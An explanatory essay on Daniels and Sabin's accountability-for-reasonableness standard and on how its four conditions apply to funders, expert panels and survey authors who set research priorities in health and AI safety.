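# Accountability for reasonableness as a test of legitimacy for research priority setting, in health and in AI safety

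## What accountability for reasonableness is and where it came from

Accountability for reasonableness is a standard from health ethics for judging how an organisation decides who gets scarce resources. It has four conditions. The organisation must make its decisions and its reasons public. Fair-minded people must be able to agree that the reasons are relevant. People must have a way to challenge a decision and get it changed. Someone must make sure that the other three conditions are met. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed the standard in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), an article about American health insurers. Public health systems in several countries have since taken it up, and some writers now want to apply it to research.

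### The insurers' problem

American health insurers had long promised to pay only for care that was "medically necessary" and not "experimental". *Rules of Medical Necessity* (Schwarcz and Monahan 2021) explains that insurers at first used these two tests only to rule out extreme cases. That changed in the 1980s and 1990s with the rise of managed care, in which the insurer oversees its members' care and tries to limit the cost. Insurers began to check a broad range of treatments against the two tests, often by requiring doctors to get approval before treating anyone. They had good reason to, since studies had found a good deal of unnecessary and ineffective care. The Cato Institute's *Getting Beyond Managed Care Backlash* reports that the share of employees in traditional insurance plans who faced some form of this review rose from 41 percent in 1987 to 95 percent by 1990. By 1996 about 63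 percent of Americans belonged to some type of managed care plan.

Insurers also limited care in less visible ways, by restricting which drugs they would pay for and by giving doctors incentives to provide fewer services, but people mostly noticed outright refusals. A refused patient could complain that the treatment would have helped, and could also ask what right an insurance company had to decide, given that it saved money by saying no. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, wrote that clinicians, patients and the public often believed that the "bottom line" alone guided such decisions, in public agencies as well as private plans.

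### Why principles were not enough

Daniels's work on real disputes of this kind persuaded him that any theory of justice is too general to resolve them, as *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (Hutton Ferris and Kniess, 2026) recounts. He had already written such a theory for health care. It explains why health has special moral importance and helps to tell just from unjust inequalities in health, but *Justice and procedure* (2009) points out that it gives little practical guidance on allocation.

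The trouble is easiest to see when nearly everyone shares the same values and still cannot agree. *Health Technology Assessment, Deliberative Process, and Ethically Contested Issues* (Daniels and van der Wilt, 2016) describes three such cases. All three arise when a health system tries to buy as much health as it can for its money, usually by counting quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year of life in full health is one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less than one.

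A QALY counts the same whoever gets it, yet many people think a gain in health matters more when it goes to someone very sick. Hardly anyone would give the sickest absolute priority, because a health system could then spend all its resources on patients it can barely help. So the sickest should get some extra weight, but no accepted principle determines how much.

People also disagree about how to weigh small benefits. Suppose a health system can spend the same money either on giving 2,000 people a hundredth of a QALY each (under four days of good health) or on saving one person who will then live 15 more healthy years. The first option yields 20 QALYs and the second 15, so maximising QALYs favours the first. Most people would save the life. They would not accept that any number of cured colds outweighs a life, but they do add up benefits when the benefits are large enough, and again there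 is no agreed cut-off for how large that is.

The third dispute is over how many lives a health system may give up to offer patients a fair chance at treatment. An HIV clinic in a city may save more lives than one in the countryside, where patients live far apart, but putting every clinic in a city would deny rural patients that chance.

Several countries with universal health coverage had run into the same difficulty. They set up national commissions to write down the principles that should govern priorities. Daniels's editorial cites the ethicist Søren Holm, who argued that these principles proved too general and unclear in practice.

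Daniels and Sabin concluded that people who cannot agree on what to decide may still agree on how to decide it. This idea is central to their book *Setting Limits Fairly* and to nearly everything else they wrote on the subject. It combines two claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The record of the commissions and the three disputes give good grounds for thinking that agreement on principles is hard. It is plausible that people agree more easily on a process, but the BMJ editorial mostly asserts this, and critics doubt that a process alone can provide so much moral justification.

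### Legitimacy and fairness

The standard is meant to secure both legitimacy and fairness, which are easily confused. Legitimacy is the moral authority of a person or body to make a decision for others. Fairness is the moral acceptability of how someone made a decision, or of what the decision gives to whom. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* uses a criminal trial to show that a decision can be legitimate without being right. After a fair trial, people can accept a verdict of "not guilty" as legitimate while believing that the defendant committed the crime. Similarly, a patient might think an insurer was wrong to refuse coverage but accept that it was entitled to decide and did so properly.

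Experts can have legitimate authority to judge the evidence without having legitimate authority to decide what should follow from it. Sabin and Daniels (2017), in *Seeking Legitimacy for DSM-5*, argue that this is true of the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the standard manual of mental disorders. In the manual's 2013 edition, the association dropped the "bereavement exclusion", a rule that had kept doctors from diagnosing major depression in many people grieving a recent death. Sabin and Daniels accept that the association has legitimate authority over scientific questions, but deny that it had any over this one, which they see as ultimately a question of ethics and public policy.

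A good process does not make every outcome acceptable. Daniels and Sabin (2008) add in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update for the BMJ, that more general requirements of justice constrain the decisions in any case. For example, a committee's discriminatory decision is still unacceptable even if the committee publishes its minutes.

### The four conditions

The **publicity** condition requires that decisions and the reasons for them be publicly accessible. Daniels justifies it by saying that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved", meaning that nobody should have to accept a decision that affects their well-being without knowing the reasons for it. A committee does not meet this condition if its members share their reasons with one another but patients never learn them.

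The **relevance** condition requires reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant to the decision. Daniels and Sabin use "fair-minded" to describe people who seek terms of cooperation they can justify to one another, not those merely bargaining for as much as they can get. In health care, these people share the goal of meeting the population's health needs fairly, and they judge each reason by its bearing on that goal. The condition does not guarantee agreement on a decision, because people can agree that a reason is relevant but disagree about how much it should count. Kapiriri and Martin (2006), in *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, claim only that it narrows the scope of controversy.

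**Revision and appeals.** People must be able to challenge a decision and have it changed when new evidence or arguments appear. Those affected by a decision may know things the decision makers missed. In his editorial, Daniels discusses a study by Singer and colleagues of committees that decided on new technologies for heart disease and cancer. Revision improved the committees' decisions by making them more sensitive to differences between patients. Daniels also argues that revision matters in the longer term. If nobody can write down adequate principles in advance, a health system has to work out its reasons case by case, and it can do that only if it can revise earlier decisions.

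**Enforcement.** Voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the other three conditions are met. Daniels and Sabin argue that people need some assurance that the decision makers are keeping to the process. Enforcement was one of the original four conditions. The 2000 editorial omits it, but the 2008 update includes it again.

Some authors call the third condition "revisability" or "appeals" and the fourth the "regulative condition", with no real difference in meaning.

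Accountability for reasonableness does not require public participation. Daniels and van der Wilt do recommend including stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the decision, including those it may harm, because this improves the deliberation. They say it does not make the process more democratic, because nobody elected the stakeholders. They also warn against token lay members who feel intimidated. On the committees Singer studied, the single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

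Decision makers do not have to announce their principles ahead of time either. Daniels places the standard between two camps in the argument over rationing, one that wants explicit rules and one that prefers to leave matters to judgement. Like the second camp, he does not require explicit rules, but he agrees with the first that decision makers should be open about their reasons.

### A last-chance therapy, step by step

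Daniels and Sabin took up the hardest refusals in a 1998 article, *Last-Chance Therapies and Managed Care*. They define a "last-chance therapy" as a treatment for a patient who has no other medical option to forestall death in the foreseeable future. Fleck (2002), in *Last Chance Therapies*, explains why refusing one is so painful. The patient is an identifiable person who wants the treatment. The shortage is of money rather than of something like donor organs, so one can always imagine finding a bit more. Yet the sums are large and the gains usually small. Fleck's examples cost about $100,000 or more per person, and one of them, the drug Herceptin, extended life by an average of five months for women with a particular form of advanced breast cancer.

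The treatment that caused insurers the most trouble in the 1990s was also for breast cancer. Doctors took out some of the patient's bone marrow, gave her doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy what remained, and then put the saved marrow back. They hoped such doses would eliminate the cancer. Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation* traces this thinking to a "more is better" mindset in medicine. Insurers often refused to pay, saying the treatment was experimental. Patients sued, and judges ruled differently on much the same facts.

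Suppose an insurer has to decide whether to cover this treatment before there are results from any good trial, and wants to satisfy all four conditions.

To meet the publicity condition, the insurer would write a coverage policy and publish it with the reasons. Calling a treatment "experimental" would not be a sufficient reason, because the word might mean that nobody knows whether the treatment works, or it might be a polite way of saying that the treatment costs too much for what it is likely to achieve. A patient needs to know which is meant, because she would argue against them differently.

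Both of those reasons could meet the relevance condition. A fair-minded patient can see that weak evidence matters when the treatment is dangerous, and that the same premiums have to pay for other members' care. She may reply that a small chance is worth more to someone who has no other, and the insurer would have to treat that as relevant too. It would not be relevant that her story had reached the television news, that she seemed likely to sue, or that a refusal would improve the year's profits, because none of these bears on meeting members' health needs fairly.

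Under the revision and appeals condition, the patient needs an appeal that takes days rather than months, heard by someone who did not make the original decision, where her doctor can argue that she differs from the patients in the existing studies. The insurer also needs a date or a trigger for reopening the policy itself. Randomised trials reported from 1999 onwards generally found that the transplants gave no survival advantage over standard chemotherapy, so an insurer that had agreed to pay for them would have had reason to stop.

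The remaining condition is enforcement. An insurer has a conflict of interest if it alone checks its own compliance. A regulator could require published reasons and outside review of appeals, or the insurer could commit itself to both and let outsiders audit the result. Lawsuits are a poor substitute. The judges in the transplant cases asked whether the treatment counted as experimental under a contract, which is a narrower question than whether the insurer had good reasons, and only patients who sued got an answer.

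Two insurers could follow this process honestly and still reach different policies, one paying for the treatment and the other refusing. Daniels and Sabin can accept that because they think reasonable people weigh the same reasons differently, but a patient whose insurer refuses would find it much harder to accept.

### From private insurers to public health systems

The four conditions are not specific to private insurance, and by 2000 Daniels was recommending them to everyone. His editorial describes a second wave of reform, in which attempts to build fair and publicly acceptable processes followed the commissions and their principles. He gives the example of Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which handles some aspects of rationing for the National Health Service.

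Eight years later, he and Sabin reported in an update that health systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden were explicitly applying the framework, as were parts of the American system such as Kaiser Permanente, a large managed care organisation, and the Veterans Administration. The standard had also helped to shape how NICE thought about including social value judgements in its work. Badano (2018) adds the Mexican government and the World Health Organization to the list of users. Researchers also turned the conditions into a checklist for auditing institutions, as Kapiriri and Martin did at a 1,500-bed public hospital in Uganda. Uptake on this scale shows that officials found the standard usable, but separate evidence is needed to show whether it improved their decisions.

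The move to public bodies brought the objection that a health agency in a democracy needs no further test, because elected politicians have already given it authority. Daniels and van der Wilt answer that democratic decisions often just add up preferences, and that a majority can prefer something wrong, such as a racist policy, whereas participants in deliberation weigh the reasons themselves. They offer their process as a supplement to ordinary democratic politics, not a replacement. This is a fair answer, but it also means that a public agency that falls short of the four conditions may still have some legitimacy from its democratic mandate, which a private insurer or foundation would lack.

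### Research priority setting

Research priority setting means deciding, or recommending, which research gets scarce money, time or staff. A research council does this when it divides its budget between cancer and malaria, and so does a panel of experts when it scores open problems in AI safety and publishes the ranking. Daniels (2016), in *Accountability for Reasonableness and Priority Setting in Health*, observes that a society must set priorities in health and in every other kind of investment because its resources are always limited. The general argument for a fair process therefore does not depend on patients being involved.

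Dupras, Dubé and colleagues (2024), in *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*, explicitly extend the standard to research. They argue that it suits decisions about who gets money for equipment, tests and salaries, as well as researchers' own choices about whom to study. Their main example is their earlier review of 58 published genetics studies, which searched the DNA of large groups of people for variants linked to traits or diseases. Each study used one of two big health databases. In 45 of the studies, the researchers left out the data from minority groups, and in 31 of those 45 they gave no justification. Some exclusions may have been sensible, but readers cannot tell which without a stated reason.

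Choosing research nevertheless differs from rationing care in ways that affect each condition. The benefits of research are far less certain. The insurer in the transplant case had thin evidence, but it had an actual treatment and some patients to argue about, whereas a funder comparing two proposals has only forecasts of what each might find. The "relevant reasons" will therefore be largely guesses, and fair-minded, well-informed people can guess very differently.

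Research may also take decades to produce benefits, if it ever does, whereas a health system can often see within a few years whether a treatment is working. A funder that waits for final results before revising its priorities will hardly ever revise them, so it has to respond to weaker signals, such as a new argument or a run of failed experiments.

Nobody can name the beneficiaries of research in advance. Fleck notes that people will pay to rescue trapped miners whatever the odds, but are much calmer about "statistical lives", meaning the deaths that a policy will cause or prevent among people no one can identify. Nearly everyone who loses from a research decision is unidentifiable in this way. A woman whose insurer refuses her a transplant can appeal, hire a lawyer or call a newspaper, but someone who will die in twenty years of a disease that a funder gave low priority does not know that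 anyone made a decision. The complaints come from scientists whose proposals were rejected, and their interests overlap only partly with those of future patients.

Research priority setting is also harder than the insurers' task because moving one topic up the list moves another down, so anyone who ranks research has to compare very different benefits for different groups. Daniels called making such comparisons under a fixed budget the more difficult task. American insurers generally considered new treatments one at a time, without comparing them with other uses of the money, and Singer's committees did not have to make such comparisons between groups of patients either.

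## Who owes the public an account: funders, panels and survey authors

Daniels and Sabin wrote their four conditions for insurers, which could refuse an individual patient a treatment. Many bodies that shape research have no such power. An expert panel usually cannot stop a grant, and someone who surveys scientists about research priorities may not know which funders will read the results. An assessor therefore has to decide whether the conditions apply to a body before checking whether it meets them.

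### Who counts as setting priorities

In *Ethics and health research priority setting*, a review of 89 documents, Millum, Sandman and Pinxten (2024) hold that anyone who makes decisions that aim to affect what research gets done is setting priorities. The scarce resources involved can include money, time, access to an MRI machine, places for trainees and patients eligible for a trial.

A funder sets research priorities directly when it chooses which applications to fund. A patient group that campaigns for more research on its disease does so indirectly, by trying to influence funders, and so does a journal that invites papers on "high-priority" topics.

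Priority setting can also be explicit or implicit. It is explicit when people know they are choosing between uses of a scarce resource and say so. A funder that says it just funds the best science is setting priorities implicitly, since its grants still affect which patients benefit.

The scope of priority setting also varies, from the trials at one hospital to health research worldwide. In *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting*, Pratt, Sheehan and colleagues (2018) point out that identifying a priority is a separate decision from applying it. A funder that ranked preventing HIV above preventing family violence would still have to choose between a vaccine trial and a trial of a sexual health education service.

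The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of body that an assessor is likely to meet.

| Body | Direct or indirect | Explicit or implicit | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Direct when it funds research, indirect when it publishes an agenda for others | Mostly explicit | A whole country |
| Charity | Direct | Explicit if it states priorities, implicit if it just picks the best applications | One disease or group of patients |
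| Private foundation | Direct | Either, depending on whether it says how it chooses | Whatever the founder chose, which may be very broad |
| Expert panel | Indirect, unless a funder has agreed to follow it | Explicit | One field or country |
| Survey author | Indirect | Explicit if the author recommends priorities, otherwise implicit at most | One field, often worldwide |

Survey authors are the hardest to classify, because the definition of priority setting depends on the author's aim. An author who publishes survey figures as "research priorities" and urges funders to act on them is setting priorities, whereas one who collects the same figures only to learn what experts believe is not. Since anyone can disclaim an aim, it is safer to judge by what the publication recommends and who receives it.

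All this establishes only that a body is setting priorities. Whether it owes strangers an explanation is a further question.

### The case for a wide duty

The philosopher Danielle Wenner argues in *The Social Value Requirement in Research* (2018) that "all individuals have standing to claim a voice in biomedical research priorities", and she applies this to private companies as well as public funders. Much work in research ethics treats clinical research as a set of dealings between sponsors, investigators and participants, which suggests that research is ethical as long as they treat one another fairly. Wenner objects that this leaves out most of the people whom research affects. Research helps determine what a health system can offer, and people cannot opt out of the institutions that govern their health system, which have deep and lasting effects on their lives. She therefore counts clinical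 research as part of what John Rawls called the "basic structure" of society, meaning the main institutions that together shape people's prospects. Rawls held that the basic structure has to be just to everyone who lives under it.

This would explain how a future patient who never took part in a study or paid for one could have a complaint about the choice of topic. But the argument is about research as a whole, and a small charity's grants hardly alter the basic structure, so an assessor cannot use it to work out how much any one body owes. It also sets a more demanding standard than accountability for reasonableness, because Daniels and Sabin do not require participation. In a lecture, *Clinical Research as Basic Structure & the Ethics of Health Research Priority-Setting*, Wenner (2021) judged recent approaches to priority setting either incompatible with the basic structure view or not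 demanding enough for it. An assessor can still draw the weaker conclusion that people with standing to claim a voice presumably have standing to ask for reasons.

Outside medicine, someone has to show that the research shapes institutions people cannot avoid. This seems plausible for AI safety research that determines which safeguards protect people who never chose to rely on AI systems. It is less obvious for theoretical work that may never affect a system anyone uses.

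Pierson and Millum (2018), in *Health Research Priority Setting*, divide the responsibility among different kinds of funder. On their account, research has more "social value" the greater its expected benefits and the worse off its likely beneficiaries. Every funder has general duties of justice and beneficence, which favour socially valuable research but do not strictly require the funder to maximise social value. Funders also have special duties that arise from the kind of organisation they are or from what they have done. For example, the state of Michigan piped contaminated water into homes in Flint and falsely assured residents that it was safe. Pierson and Millum argue that if the state does not properly compensate those residents, its health research funders should favour studies likely to help them, such as research on children exposed to lead.

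The duties that come with a funder's role differ a good deal:

- A government spends money that it took in taxes, so it has no freedom to favour causes it happens to like. Philosophers disagree about whether it may put its own residents ahead of foreigners.
- An international body such as the World Health Organization owes duties to the states that support it. It can best meet them by funding research that those states cannot or will not fund.
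- A nonprofit has made a promise to its donors in its mission statement. The American Heart Association should fund cost-effective research on heart disease and stroke for the neediest people, but it has no such duty to fund equally good work on something else.
- A company has to try to make a profit for its shareholders, but it should not exploit market failures to do so. In 2000 Pfizer sold the drug fluconazole, which treats infections in people with AIDS, for more than 28 times as much in South Africa as a generic version cost in Thailand. A company that has profited in this way should put money into socially valuable research.

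These duties concern what to fund, whereas Daniels and Sabin are concerned with how an organisation decides and explains itself. The two are closely connected, because people to whom a funder owes something need to be able to find out whether they are getting it, and they cannot do that if the funder keeps its reasons secret. A duty to let people participate is harder to derive. Millum and Pierson (2019), in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries on “Health Research Priority Setting”*, support inclusive processes where these lead to better allocations, but are unsure whether there is any other reason to use them. They worry that a fully inclusive panel might underfund mental health because its members shared common prejudices about mental illness.

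### Donors who spend their own money

A private donor can say that nobody else has a claim on the money. Someone who gives to breast cancer research does not have to explain to lung cancer patients why they got nothing, and a foundation seems to inherit this freedom from its founders. The bioethicist Douglas MacKay raised this objection with Pierson and Millum, and their response illustrates the difficulty. If founders may set up a charity for Americans with heart disease rather than for people with tropical diseases, it is hard to see why the charity should not be free to favour research that mostly helps wealthy, well-insured heart patients.

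The objection also has a commercial version. MRCT Center's *Medical Need or Market Opportunity* (2025), a summary of a discussion among bioethicists and others, records one participant's view that companies are accountable only to the shareholders who fund their work. Other participants warned that if returns fell, investors would leave and fewer drugs would reach the market.

Millum and Pierson answer that nonprofits and companies are not spending purely private money, because governments support them with tax breaks and protection from liability. They argue that governments can justify this support only if the organisations promote social justice. In their original article they add that health research bears on human rights, including the right to health care, so private funders have less discretion than they would in distributing other goods. They admit that this position needs more work.

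The tax argument is not enough on its own to show that donors owe the public an account. Governments often give tax breaks to opera companies too, and few people think an opera company owes the public a justification for its choice of operas. A donor could also escape the argument by giving up the tax break, even though the donor's effect on everyone else would be the same.

The power of large donors is a better reason to demand an account. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that big foundations turn private wealth into public influence with very few checks. Unlike a company or a politician, an endowed foundation has no customers or voters to lose. Emma Saunders-Hastings, also a political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that even generous and effective giving can be objectionable when it gives donors unequal power over other citizens.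 If she is right, even honestly earned money does not give a donor authority over other people.

Interviews with funders offer some support for Reich's worry. *Rationalizing Science*, a comparison of public, industry and nonprofit funders, found that nonprofits that depended on fundraising cared about patients and possible health gains, while philanthropists cared about basic research and research for its own sake. Perhaps the fundraisers think about patients because they must keep asking the public for money, although philanthropists may just have different interests.

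Reich also defends foundations, which he thinks can back slow, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. A foundation that had to please everyone would probably stop backing them. This is a good reason to let foundations make unpopular choices, but not to let them keep quiet about why they made them.

The argument from power also implies that small donors owe the public much less of an account than large ones. Someone who gives a few thousand pounds to a hospital's research fund need not explain the gift to anyone. A foundation that supplies most of the money in a small field largely decides which questions people study and which researchers stay in work, and the applicants it rejects have few other places to go. It is much like an insurer whose members cannot switch plans. The objection that the money is private therefore protects a donor's choice of cause, but it does little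 to justify secrecy once the donor dominates a field.

### Rankings that only advise

Panels and survey authors can instead argue that they do not spend any money. A funder who dislikes their ranking can ignore it. Demanding an appeals process from people who have only published an opinion seems excessive and might discourage them from publishing.

There is evidence that funders do ignore such advice. The James Lind Alliance is a British organisation that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about treatments. It commissioned *Scoping research priority setting (and the presence of PPI in priority setting)* (Staley and Hanley, 2008) to find out what research funders did with priorities. (PPI stands for patient and public involvement.) Staley and Hanley looked at the websites of 104 clinical research organisations and analysed 55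 of them, of which 52 funded research. Almost all of the 52 were charities or other voluntary bodies. They also interviewed staff at 22 funders that identified priorities or commissioned research.

All 52 funders used some form of peer review to choose projects, and most waited for researchers to propose ideas. Twenty-one had identified research priorities, but only seven limited proposals to those topics. None of the 22 funders interviewed made a proposal's fit with a research priority "a major or explicit part" of its funding decisions. Some of them funded priority topics so rarely that they had no formal mechanism for doing so.

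A few of the 22 funders did accept only applications on their priority topics, but those topics were often so broad that they placed no real limit on researchers. A proposal could easily qualify, and the funder would then choose between proposals largely on scientific merit. Staley and Hanley thought priorities had most effect when a funder commissioned projects to answer specific questions, which only four of the 22 did.

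These interviews are from 2008 and cover one country. The researchers also mostly picked funders whose websites mentioned priorities or commissioned research, so funders in general may have paid even less attention to priorities. There is little later evidence. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, note that few studies have examined how the Alliance's partnerships plan for what comes after they agree on a list.

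The available evidence suggests that the problem persists. Pierson and Millum (2021) examined the criteria that the largest public and nonprofit health funders used to review applications. Most funders had concrete criteria for scientific quality, but few explicitly told reviewers to consider how big a health problem was or who would benefit from the research. Millum, Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *The imperative to embed ethics in health research priority-setting*, report that many funders still do not say how they decide their priorities.

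An assessor cannot judge whether funders spent their money fairly by examining a ranking they did not use, even if the process that produced it was perfect. At the British charities, the people who chose between applications were implicitly setting priorities in the name of scientific merit. The funders who relied on those judgements should give the public an account. Otherwise a charity could consult its patients, publish and explain their ten most important questions, and carry on funding what it funded before.

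When a funder follows a panel's ranking, the panel is in effect deciding, so its defence that it only advises is much weaker. There is also a danger that nobody will answer for the result, because the funder can say that it relied on the experts, who can say that they only advised.

Experts can also constrain a funder that does not follow their ranking closely. In the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative method, which Millum, Sandman and Pinxten describe, a small working group defines the exercise and asks many experts for research ideas. The group merges similar ideas into one list. Experts then score each idea on criteria such as whether research could answer the question and how it would affect equity. People from the wider community can set the weight of each criterion.

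The weights can easily change the order. Suppose one project scores 0.9 for answerability and 0.4 for equity, while another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights the second project wins, by 0.70 to 0.65. If answerability counts twice as much as equity, the first wins by about 0.73 to 0.67. If the panel has published the separate scores, a funder can redo this sum with its own weights, though only for ideas that made it onto the list. One speaker in the MRCT Center discussion warned that specialists may favour research in their own fields and neglect what the wider population needs. A funder who sees only the finished ranking would have trouble noticing this.

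### Following the chain from list to grants

An assessor should therefore look at every stage, from the list of candidates to the scores and then the grants, and ask who decided, what reasons they gave and how someone could get the decision changed. A good answer about the scores does not make up for a bad one about the grants.

How much accountability to demand should depend on how much the ranking influences funding. Millum, Aguilera and colleagues, describing recent guidance from the World Health Organization, write that the effort put into priority setting should be proportional to what is at stake, and it makes sense to treat accountability the same way. An assessor can estimate a ranking's influence by finding out how much of the field's money comes from funders who use it and how closely their grants follow it. It also matters whether researchers who lose out can get money elsewhere.

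If no funder uses a survey, its author owes little more than good scholarship, which includes reporting who received the survey, how many replied, where the list came from and how the scores were combined, and correcting mistakes. Once funders consult the survey's ranking, its organisers should also give reasons for their criteria and let outsiders propose missing topics before the scoring starts. The funders should publish what they did with the ranking and why they departed from it. When a ranking largely determines a budget, the panel and the funder together should meet all four conditions in full, including appeals and some outside check that they follow the process.

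A survey author cannot control what other people do with the results, so it would be unfair to hold the author to a higher standard because a foundation adopted the survey years later without asking. The foundation should make up for whatever the survey lacks, for example by inviting objections before it spends any money. An author who lobbies the foundation to adopt the ranking takes on more of the responsibility.

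Suppose an author surveys 60 specialists about 30 topics, and a foundation that provides most of the field's money decides to fund the top five. A researcher working on the sixth topic should complain to the foundation, because it chose the cut-off, and the gap between fifth and sixth place may be much smaller than the disagreement among the specialists. A researcher whose topic was never on the list can ask the author why it was left out, but will also need an answer from the foundation, since only the foundation can pay to correct the omission. If the foundation had praised the survey but then funded its usual applicants, both researchers could ignore the survey and ask the foundation to explain its grants.

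## Giving reasons: the publicity and relevance conditions in practice

If a foundation funds the top five topics and a researcher's topic comes sixth, she can argue against the result only if she knows how the organisers reached it. The publicity condition entitles her to know this, and the relevance condition limits the reasons they can give her. Organisers can easily fail both conditions while believing they are being open, because they can publish a great deal without publishing their reasons.

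### What a ranking has to publish

In 2004, the Canadian province of Ontario began a strategy to shorten waiting times in five areas: cancer, heart procedures, cataract surgery, joint replacements and diagnostic scans. In *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* (2007), Bruni, Laupacis and colleagues studied the strategy using 25 documents and 28 interviews. The strategy had a website, a newsletter and press briefings, and its leaders put every expert panel's report online within ten working days. But outsiders could not learn how or why the panels reached their decisions. Participants described eight factors they had considered, including hospital capacity, equity between regions and the chance of success. None of these was binding, panel members stressed different ones, and the public never saw the list. Patients could look up the wait for a hip replacement in each part of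 the province, but they could not find out how much regional equity had counted in the decisions.

The choice of the five areas was even more obscure. The federal government had made it before Ontario's panels met, and one interviewee thought the areas "came off the top of somebody's head". Others thought politicians had picked the complaints of ageing baby boomers. Bruni and colleagues found no documents showing that the public had chosen the areas.

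The organisers of a research ranking can avoid these failures by publishing six things:

- How they listed the options. Readers need to know who proposed topics, which proposals the organisers merged or dropped, and why. A topic that never made the list has no score, so nobody can spot the omission by studying the scores.
- Who took part and how the organisers chose them. This includes how many people they invited, how many replied and what the participants stood to gain from the result. If the organisers used a language model to propose or score topics, they should say so.
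- The criteria, in the exact words that the scorers saw, together with any weights and who set them.
- The scores for each option on each criterion, with the number of people who left the question blank.
- The reasons why each option ended up where it did, at least for those near the cut-off.
- The dissent, meaning how far the participants disagreed and the best arguments of those who lost.

Daniels and Sabin require only the decision and its reasons. The other items belong on the list because readers cannot test the reasons without them.

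Organisers do not have to name who gave each score. When the World Health Organization (WHO) asked funders in 2009 for their views on some research priorities, sixteen representatives took part on condition of anonymity, and they might have been less frank otherwise. Readers mostly need to know what kinds of people took part and what interests they had.

Few organisers publish this much. *Global Insights on the Involvement of Ethnic Minority Populations*, a 2025 review of priority-setting studies, found none that covered every item on a checklist of good practice. Millum and colleagues describe an analysis of 2,145 research priorities that WHO's technical programmes in Geneva issued between 2002 and 2017. Most of the programmes had consulted experts, but the three published methods it names account for only about one in eight of the priorities (269). A panel can explain its decisions well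 without using a published method, but readers then depend entirely on what the panel chose to write down.

Some writers think that publicity also requires organisers to take their reasons to the people affected. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* argues that leaders must "push" the message out to all segments of the public. This matters a great deal for research because future patients will not be searching a funder's website. Organisers can at least send a plain summary to the groups that represent them.

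### Why scores are not reasons

Publishing scores is not enough to explain priorities, though many organisers treat scores as the explanation. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method shows why. Experts answer a few questions about each research idea. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia*, which reports a WHO-coordinated exercise, gives the usual scoring rule. A "yes" counts as 1, a "no" as 0, and an informed but undecided answer as 0.5. Experts leave a question blank if they do not know enough to answer it. The organisers then add up the answers and divide by the number of answers received.

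Suppose ten experts consider whether a study could answer some question, and the idea scores 0.5. All ten might be undecided. Five might have said yes and five no, which is a dispute someone should look into. Or one might have said yes and one no, while the other eight left a blank because they didn't know. A funder should respond differently in each case but can't tell them apart from the score alone.

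The score also gives a researcher whose topic was not chosen no reasons to respond to. If she learns just that her topic scored 0.5, she can only say that she would have scored it higher. But if she learns that five experts doubted whether any hospital could recruit enough patients, she can name a hospital that has done it.

In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025) describes the scores as a measure of the experts' "collective optimism". This is a fair description, although Rudan led the method's development and is naturally enthusiastic about it. Newer versions add confidence intervals, a measure of agreement and a way to detect clusters of like-minded scorers. These additions help show how much the experts disagree, but not what they disagree about.

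The Delphi method does better here. A panel answers questions and explains its answers, the organisers circulate the explanations, and the panel answers again, sometimes for several rounds. The organisers therefore already have a set of reasons, and to meet the publicity condition they need only share them outside the panel. In a review of 165 health exercises published between 2001 and 2014, which Millum and colleagues cite, 24 percent used Delphi and 26 percent used CHNRI.

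Any ranking that averages many opinions may match nobody's own view. For example, an option can come first because everyone placed it second, each for a different reason. The organisers cannot then honestly give a single reason on the panel's behalf, but they could ask each scorer for a sentence about their highest and lowest scores and publish the main arguments on each side. A funder that acts on the ranking has made its own decision, so it can say which of those arguments it found persuasive.

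### Which reasons are relevant

Reasons must be relevant as well as public. The relevance condition restricts what the reasons can be, which is why *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health* calls it a substantive requirement rather than a procedural one. An assessor applying it has to decide what the ranking is for, then consider whether each reason bears on that purpose in a way that those who lose out could accept.

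Daniels and Sabin first defined relevant reasons as those that bear on "pursuing appropriate patient care under necessary resource constraints" (quoted in *Who decides who goes first?*). Research needs a different purpose. Millum and colleagues found near-universal agreement in the literature that health research should improve people's health or well-being and distribute the benefits fairly. An organisation with a narrower mission can adopt a narrower purpose, so a heart charity can reject a study simply because it is about cancer.

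The fair-minded people who judge the reasons do not have to be neutral. The mother of a child with a rare disease may badly want research on it. She is fair-minded if she argues on grounds she would also accept from others. For example, she can point out that companies neglect rare diseases because so few patients would buy the drugs. The parent of a child with asthma can see that this matters, even while thinking that asthma research would help far more children. But the mother cannot expect that parent to accept that her child should come first because he is hers.

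*Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) lists about sixteen criteria that an exercise might use. Most pass this test easily, such as whether an intervention would be affordable or whether only the privileged would get it. "Attractiveness", the chance that the research would appear in a high-impact journal, fails because it benefits the researchers and patients have no reason to care about it. If the organisers think that such journals publish more reliable work, they should ask about reliability instead.

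"Attractiveness to funders" is a harder case. At the WHO meeting in 2009, representatives of funding agencies ranked the top ten research priorities for each of five major causes of child death by how likely their agencies were to fund them. They also divided an imaginary $100 among the ten. The average amount per priority ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. Funders often disagreed with researchers about what was attractive. Rudan concludes that priority-setting exercises should take funders' preferences into account, since otherwise the results may have less influence on what gets funded.

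This is sensible advice about influence, but funders' likely support for a topic is not a reason to support it. A disease that funders have always neglected would score badly on this criterion because of that neglect, and funders could then use the ranking as an excuse to continue. Their preferences are still useful information, which the organisers can publish beside the ranking without adding it to the total.

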